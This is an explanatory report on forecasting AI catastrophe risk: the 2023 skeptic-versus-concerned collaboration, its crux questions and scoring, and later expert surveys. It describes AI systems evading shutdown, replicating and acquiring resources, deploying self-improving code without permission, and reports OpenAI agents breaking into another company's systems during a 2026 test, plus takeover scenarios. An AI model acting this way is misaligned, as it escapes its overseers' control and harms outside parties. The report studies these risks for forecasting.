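| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Most of the agreement came from widening the question to include outcomes short of extinction, and the rest came from extending the period to a thousand years. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, it was less than five times as high, and over the full thousand years it was only a third higher.

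The remaining disagreement is mostly about extinction that AI causes without any human intending it. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to a large fall in wellbeing through misuse, at 4% compared with 2%.

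The figures of 30% and 40% suggest closer agreement than the individual answers do. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding every listed outcome for a thousand years, and at least three quarters of the concerned participants gave a lower chance. The survey also doesn't show that discussion produced the agreement. The organizers had no earlier answers for comparison, so the two camps may have agreed about the distant future all along.

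The groups also differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

The skeptics' date is surprising because they were about as sure as the concerned group that powerful AI would exist by 2100. They expected a delay of centuries after that for several reasons. They thought that even if AI could do more than 95% of human cognitive tasks, many important ones might still require people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Machines might also be slow to master the physical work needed to gain control of resources. The median skeptic saw a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not deploy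 it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned median was 4%. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up further research so much that any delay would be short. They thought it could act in the physical world without robots, by working through computer systems or by bribing and blackmailing people.

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Someone who expects centuries to pass between powerful AI and the loss of human control expects society to have that long to notice and fix problems. Even so, many of the skeptics considered their own figures alarming. One called a 1% risk high, and another said policy should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

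### Different ways of reasoning

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary, so some of their disagreement had little to do with any forecast about AI. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would disappear within decades. Given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived, the concerned group saw the extraordinary claim as the one that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

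One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described the difference as "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that must all occur for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The choice of method can matter more than the numbers used. If extinction requires five steps and each has a one in four chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five successes and each is 95% likely, the risk is about 23%. These results are close to the two camps' starting medians, and neither calculation uses an obviously unreasonable number. Both methods describe the same future and should in principle agree, so a person who got such different answers from them would know that at least one list was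 wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One objected that it would count as one only if the concerned group reasoned the same way about other subjects, and that an exception for AI could be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference was built into the debate, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record. The first reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whichever side has to make them, so when one fails to persuade people with good predictive records, that is a strong signal against it.

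That reply is somewhat persuasive, but those good records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and skill on such questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. The project also tested the worldview explanation less than the others. The organizers drew it from comments in the forum, on calls and in a closing survey, and did not measure how participants reasoned about anything other than AI. The correlation across risks in the 2022 tournament gives the explanation some independent support. Personality may also play a part. The organizers thought skeptics might be more conscientious, because they tended to spend longer on each question and met more deadlines.

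### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Opponents in other disputes seldom convert each other either. Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). Philip Tetlock also worked on both of the AI projects. About 34% of the scholars reported that someone's beliefs had changed, and 24% that nobody's had. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each side's theory held but not that either side was right overall. Personal conflicts were generally minor. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the sample includes only scholars who finished their projects.

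*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes et al., 2025) addressed a long-running dispute among psychologists over whether conservatives, extremists of both kinds, or neither are especially slow to change their beliefs in response to evidence. The collaborators ran two studies with 6,181 people in total. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the effects of extremism were also very small and not fully consistent. The team concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity were probably unwarranted. The results did not favor any camp, but all of them now had a measured limit on the size of the disputed effect.

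Even a joint experiment can miss the point in dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. Some theories made a clear prediction about a given experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters had little confidence in the prediction. Looking for a test about which every theory made a prediction could also lead to one that concerned only a side issue. Supporters would then have little reason to give up a theory that failed the test.

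The debate about AI risk has the same problem, but it is harder to solve. The psychologists could recruit several thousand people and get an answer before their project ended. The 22 participants in 2023 could not run an experiment on the question that divided them, so they settled for writing down in advance which events before 2030 would change their estimates.

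## What each side said would change its mind, and what has happened since

The participants and organizers of the 2023 collaboration proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organizers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. Rosenberg and colleagues published the exact wording of the questions, so anyone can check them against later events.

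For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The organizers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe after a no would have to be for their answers to be consistent. Most participants seem to have treated a yes as evidence about the state of the world. For example, someone might think regulation helps but still raise their estimate if the US regulated AI, because they expect governments to pass regulation only once AI has become alarming.

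### How the cruxes were scored

The value of information (VOI) of a crux is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the formula is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

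If a forecaster's score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, KL is how much higher someone who believes *p* expects to score by forecasting *p* instead of *q*.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a yes to the crux question at 35%. A yes would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences between these new estimates and her original one are about 0.0080 and 0.0027. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045. The most informative possible question is whether the catastrophe will happen, which has a VOI of 0.217 for Alice, so this crux has about 2% of the maximum VOI. Comparing the camps requires percentages of the maximum, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove.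 The maximum VOI is 0.0034 for that person and 0.24 for someone at 25%.

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It starts from a two-way gap, the KL from the first person's probability to the second's plus the KL in the other direction. This sum simplifies to

gap = (difference in probability) × (difference in log-odds)

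so it combines the gap in percentage points with the log-odds gap. VOD is the gap now minus the expected gap after the crux resolves:

VOD = gap now − [*w* × gap if C + (1 − *w*) × gap if not C]

The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so the weight *w* is the probability that corresponds to the geometric mean of their odds. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative.

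For example, the crux for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both aliases), is whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
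| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability of a yes is 22.2%. On the KL scale, the gap is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a yes or 0.401 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.466, which is 5.35% smaller than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the current gap of 22.7 points and get 21.5. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives 21.7. By either method, the best question found in months of searching would be expected to reduce this pair's disagreement by only about one point.

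Even that small reduction depends on the compromise weight. If Yael is right about the chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible later estimates average to the present 22.9%. If Blake is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes.

### What would move each camp

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be consistent with each other.

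| Question | Chance of yes (concerned / skeptical) | Concerned estimate after yes / no | Skeptical estimate after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find self-replication, resource acquisition and shutdown evasion | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's extinction estimate reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
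| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI reliably writes long bug-free programs | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about self-replication and shutdown, counting both its short and long versions, was expected to narrow disagreement the most in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs. A yes would multiply the median skeptic's risk estimate by ten. But both groups thought a yes was unlikely, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering its estimates after a no. A no would mean that years of progress had passed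 without these abilities appearing.

The concerned participants disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer than expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities by 2030. One skeptic, James, doubted that a yes would matter much, because models might have the three abilities "only barely" and need not harm anyone, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

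The skeptics expected to learn little from this question mainly because they were so confident that the answer would be no. With their own odds, the median value of information (VOI) for them was 0.00000076. When the organizers used the concerned group's odds but kept the skeptics' own updates, the median rose to 0.000091, about 120 times as high.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes. US economic growth of 4% a year would not change either group's median estimate, and more than half of each group thought it had little to do with AI risk. AI writing long bug-free programs would not change the median skeptic's estimate, and for the concerned group the question had only 0.48% of the maximum value of information.

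Much faster economic growth mattered more. The one question with a later deadline was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried if the answer were yes, eight less worried and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how dangerous AI could become.

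Among the questions resolving by 2030, each side's best crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. The skeptics' peers were the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and the concerned group's were five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The organizers suspected that participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new information, and thought it less likely that they were simply conforming. Either way, these answers give little idea of what would persuade the peers.

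The question about the five researchers was also the most divergent crux. If three of them halved their estimates, the concerned group would be much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their own estimates. One skeptic, Gus, saw little reason to follow people whose arguments had not yet persuaded him, and said his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. The second most divergent crux resolving by 2030 was whether the US would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. Every concerned participant would be less worried if it did, while the median skeptic's estimate would not change.

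These rankings come from only 11 people on each side. When the organizers resampled the participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, the concerned group's top questions mostly stayed in the same order. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but much of the order further down their list was noise.

### Red flags and green flags

Value of information (VOI) gives little weight to unlikely events, even those that would be shocking if they happened. The organizers therefore listed "red flags", which would raise a group's estimate sharply, and "green flags", which would lower it.

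The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1%. Two AI-caused disasters within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first, would raise it the most, to 1.3%, but the skeptics gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening. An AI that swayed a democratic election without anyone directing it to would raise the estimate to about 1%. The events that would lower the estimate had smaller effects. A collapse in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would halve it to 0.05%, and an enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%.

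The same pause would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 9%. An alignment solution that most careful experts thought should work in principle would lower it to 2%. The concerned group would choose which experts had to be convinced, which may be why the skeptics would not react to such a solution. Another green flag was a language model that no prompt could get to describe violence. The participants cared little about the violence itself, but such a guarantee would require a much better understanding of how these models work. The concerned group's main red flag was war between major powers, at 40%.

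### A second search for cruxes

The institute also interviewed experts to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in which 21 experts and three superforecasters described events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each was. The most informative, at 6.3% of the maximum value of information, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's rights or property, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

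The highest-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and alignment. There were only eight raters, and the experts were all highly concerned, so it is hard to say whether that difference comes from training or from prior views. Metaculus, a forecasting website, later opened four of the most informative questions to the public in its *Conditional Trees* (2024) series.

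Better questions may not be enough. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects that people who disagree often see the world differently. A shared list of events shows which events matter to each person, but it can miss a disagreement about how to break the problem into parts.

### Where the questions stand in December 2026

Several events since 2023 bear on the collaboration's questions. In the table, "partly met" means part of what the question describes has happened, and "open" means no known event settles it. These labels are provisional readings of the questions' published wording, which leaves some final decisions to expert panels.

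| Question | What a yes requires by 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and shutdown evasion | METR, an independent evaluator, or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Partly met |
| Novel mathematics | AI supplies the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem | Resolved: yes |
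| AI writes AI | Without being asked, an AI writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | Partly met |
| Shutdown for power-seeking | A developer tries to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behavior | Partly met |
| Required testing | The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | Open |
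| Warning shot | AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | Open |
| Alignment researchers | At least three of the five say their estimates have halved | Open, leaning no |
| Superforecasters | A new survey in 2030 finds a median extinction estimate of at least 5% | Open until 2030 |

Novel mathematics is the clearest case. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics had put the chance of a yes on this question at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, so the proof surprised both. But neither group had expected a yes to change its estimate of the risk much. The concerned group's median would be 20% after a yes, slightly lower than after a no, and the skeptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

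The question on self-replication and shutdown is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which is evidence that models can gain access to resources nobody gave them. But that is only one of the three abilities, and a yes depends on what evaluators conclude about all three. The wording is also unclear about how hard the shutdown must be to evade. Keeping spare copies running on rented computers would be much easier than surviving inside a secured data center.

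The same break-in counts as power-seeking under the wording of the shutdown question, which lists hacking among the qualifying behaviors. The developer must also try to disable or destroy the system, but can do so at any time after the behavior, so a company that retired the model years later because it was out of date might technically satisfy the question. The skeptics would learn very little from such a yes about whether AI was dangerous, although their median estimate was supposed to rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

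AI systems already help write AI software, but at their developers' request. For the answer to be yes, an AI would have to start the work and deploy the result on its own initiative. Every concerned participant had said this would make them more worried.

Voluntary agreements and state laws don't count as required testing. The concerned group gave required testing an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 10%, one of the widest gaps on any event, yet neither group's median estimate would change if it happened. A warning shot would matter more, raising the concerned group's median to 32% and the skeptics' to 0.25%. A break-in like the one in July would count as a warning shot only if it caused deaths or economic damage on the required scale.

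### Christiano and the other named researchers

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

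A week later, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

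These figures aren't direct answers to the 2023 question. A takeover that left most people alive would not count as an existential catastrophe under the collaboration's definition, and Christiano was talking about the next few years, not the whole period to 2100. Someone can also come to expect the danger sooner without raising their estimate of the total risk. Still, Christiano described a change from a hypothetical future risk to a severe one within 6 to 12 months, which is hard to reconcile with a halved estimate.

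Soares is also unlikely to report halving his estimate of the risk, since he co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If neither he nor Christiano reports a halving by 2030, the question can resolve yes only if Nanda, Ngo and Shah all do. Based on the participants' 2023 answers, a no would leave the concerned group's median at about 32% and the skeptics' median unchanged. The skeptics didn't say how they would respond if these researchers became more worried, but their reasons for ignoring good news from the researchers would also apply to bad news.

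Christiano's reasons also show how hard it is to predict what will change someone's mind. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In 2023, the concerned participants had expected a single famous result to leave them slightly less worried. They had spent about ten minutes on that question, which did not cover hundreds of results arriving at once.

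### Whether anyone updated as expected

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out a related plan to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risk. The institute has also started a monthly survey of experts and superforecasters, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but it has a new panel and its own questions.

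The institute does not appear to have asked the 22 participants again, so no one knows whether they updated as promised. The mathematics question could already provide a small test. If they updated as they said in 2023 they would, the proof alone would have left the median skeptic at about 0.12% and the median concerned participant at about 20%. But the proof arrived alongside many other developments, and the participants had given their answers for one event at a time. If a new survey found a skeptic at 1%, that person might have updated as expected on each event, or might have been persuaded by something that was not on the list.

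## How expert forecasts moved as AI advanced

Unlike the 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration, other groups have answered similar questions more than once, and some forecasts from 2022 can now be checked. Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have come to expect faster and larger effects from AI, and the two groups have moved closer together. There is much less evidence that their estimates of catastrophic risk have changed.

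### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. Four of these asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
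|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For a typical result, the experts' probability was about 3 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would put the ratio for all four results together at about 65, but that assumes the results are independent. They are closely related, since faster progress in general would produce all of them. By either figure, the experts had the better idea of how fast AI would advance. A skeptic could accept this and still think that fast-advancing AI is unlikely to kill people.

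Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where they again expected faster change. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

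The institute ran the tournament partly to see whether people could settle the dispute about catastrophe by finding those who forecast well in the short run and adopting their view of the long run. It sorted participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so there was no reason to expect the most accurate quarter to give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

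Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which could hide a real link. The questions also favored forecasters who expected little to change, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. But expecting little to change was a poor guide to AI's test results, and the concerned camp thinks it is a poor guide to catastrophe as well.

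More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of nine, but a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the tournament's rare events are lopsided in this way, so we learn very little about who was right if they don't happen.

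### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks a standing group for forecasts every month and is meant to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel asked one of its broadest questions, which was how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

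| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by just over half, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Both groups' forecasts rose, but the superforecasters' rose twice as much. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

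Individual forecasts changed much less uniformly than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of this movement must be noise, since people rarely answer a question exactly the same way nine months apart. But after nine months of rapid progress, a sizable minority expected less from AI than before.

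Superforecasters had previously expected AI milestones later than the experts did, but now they predicted similar or earlier dates. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

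The superforecasters may have moved more because they had been further off. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd is a panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had some stake in the result, but he also reports his own misses. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had solved 94% by September.

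Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters had expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. People who think AI will transform society slowly can therefore keep that view while accepting that they misjudged AI's abilities.

Forecasters can expect AI to have a larger impact without worrying more about it. In spring 2026, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive.

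### Eight years of researcher surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run a longer series of surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Unlike the panel, the series draws new respondents each round, so it can show a change in the typical answer but not whether any one person changed their mind.

AI Impacts reported that the expected arrival of human-level AI moved one to five decades closer between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round. The date for an even chance of automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, so the difference of nearly 70 years between the answers suggests that researchers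 don't hold very firm views about either.

Researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed, even though they came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, with human extinction as the example. A steady median can hide some movement, because 5% is a popular round number and many people could change their answers without shifting the midpoint. A separate question about extinction in 2023 also had a median of 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave very high figures. Still, if the earlier expected arrival had made most researchers much more worried, the median should have risen.

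Some of the change between rounds may come from changes in how the survey was run. In 2023, AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022, changed the order of some questions, and asked some participants a new question about extinction within the next 100 years.

In the 2024 round, over 1,000 researchers were asked when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. On a similar question in the panel's second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled that question in November 2026, but neither camp in the 2023 collaboration had expected such a result to change its estimate of the risk much.

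### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In May and June 2026, the panel asked experts about catastrophe, using the usual definition of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Experts gave forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with figures from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) for experts who assumed no particular scenario.

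| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert puts the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 5%, which is between the two camps' forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast rises to 10%, the low end of the concerned camp's range. The median expert would attribute about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress were rapid, and about 30% if it were slow.

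The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it can't show whether superforecasters, who have nearly caught up with experts on AI's importance, also moved closer to them on catastrophe. The survey has also been done only once, before the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the autumn's series of mathematical results. Repeating it would show more than any comparison with older surveys can.

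The institute has started collecting more frequent forecasts from AI models. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, and in September the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the panel experts' forecasts. But the models' forecasts also varied, with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%. Accuracy on short-run questions is no better a guide to long-run accuracy for models than it was for people.

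### Comparisons that mislead

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and in 2026 the panel's experts gave 5%. The drop could come entirely from who was asked rather than from experts becoming less worried. The tournament drew many of its experts from circles where AI risk is a common concern, while the panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

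Estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard University a version of the researchers' extinction question. Before the event began, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The paper lists several possible reasons for the gap, including an audience that had chosen to attend, a slightly different question and two more years of AI progress.

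Definitions can cause even larger differences. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged 18 of the risks at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two results are compatible because the MIT study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, while the panel's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

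Answers to policy questions are also hard to compare across surveys. A larger share of researchers favored a slowdown in the survey Sandle reported in November 2026 than in the 2023 survey. Opinion may well have shifted, but the later question was about the most advanced systems, and a researcher could want to slow those while speeding up AI in general.

Even a single survey can be misread. The panel's first report originally described the experts' forecast as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a forum user known as titotal objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, and so ruled out a majority, would answer 23%. An expert who saw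 a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would could give the same answer.

### What remains when everyone assumes the same progress

If the dispute about catastrophe were mainly about how fast AI will advance, it should shrink when everyone assumes the same speed. The panel's data allow a rough check. The median expert's odds of catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high assuming rapid progress as assuming slow progress. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's odds were about 210 times the skeptics'. If every skeptic had been assuming slow progress and every concerned participant rapid progress, and both responded to speed as the panel's median expert does, the difference in assumed speed would account for about a third of the gap in log-odds.

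The true share is probably smaller, because the two groups gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI by 2100. The calculation is also rough, since the collaboration asked about a rarer outcome and some people may react to speed more strongly than the median expert. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament reacted about as strongly as the median expert. When asked to assume AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, they slightly more than quadrupled their estimated chance of extinction from AI, though it stayed below 2%.

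*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) measured disagreement in another way, by splitting the total variance of experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance between experts' central forecasts

About half of the total variance in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and about half came from disagreement between experts. Suppose, for example, that there were two equal camps whose members were all equally unsure. If the variance were split evenly between uncertainty and disagreement, the camps' central forecasts would be two standard deviations apart, so each camp would see the other's best guess as quite unlikely. If new evidence brought everyone to the same central forecast, half of the variance would remain.

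That result doesn't apply to catastrophe. For an event that either happens or doesn't, most of the variance comes from not knowing which it will be. If two equal groups gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, the difference between the groups would account for only about 11% of the total variance, even though one probability is about 170 times the other. Splitting the variance this way also doesn't show whether experts disagree about AI's progress or about what that progress would do.

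Forecasts of AI's benefits suggest that the second kind of disagreement is substantial, since groups asked to assume the same AI in 2030 still expected different outcomes in 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term where poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

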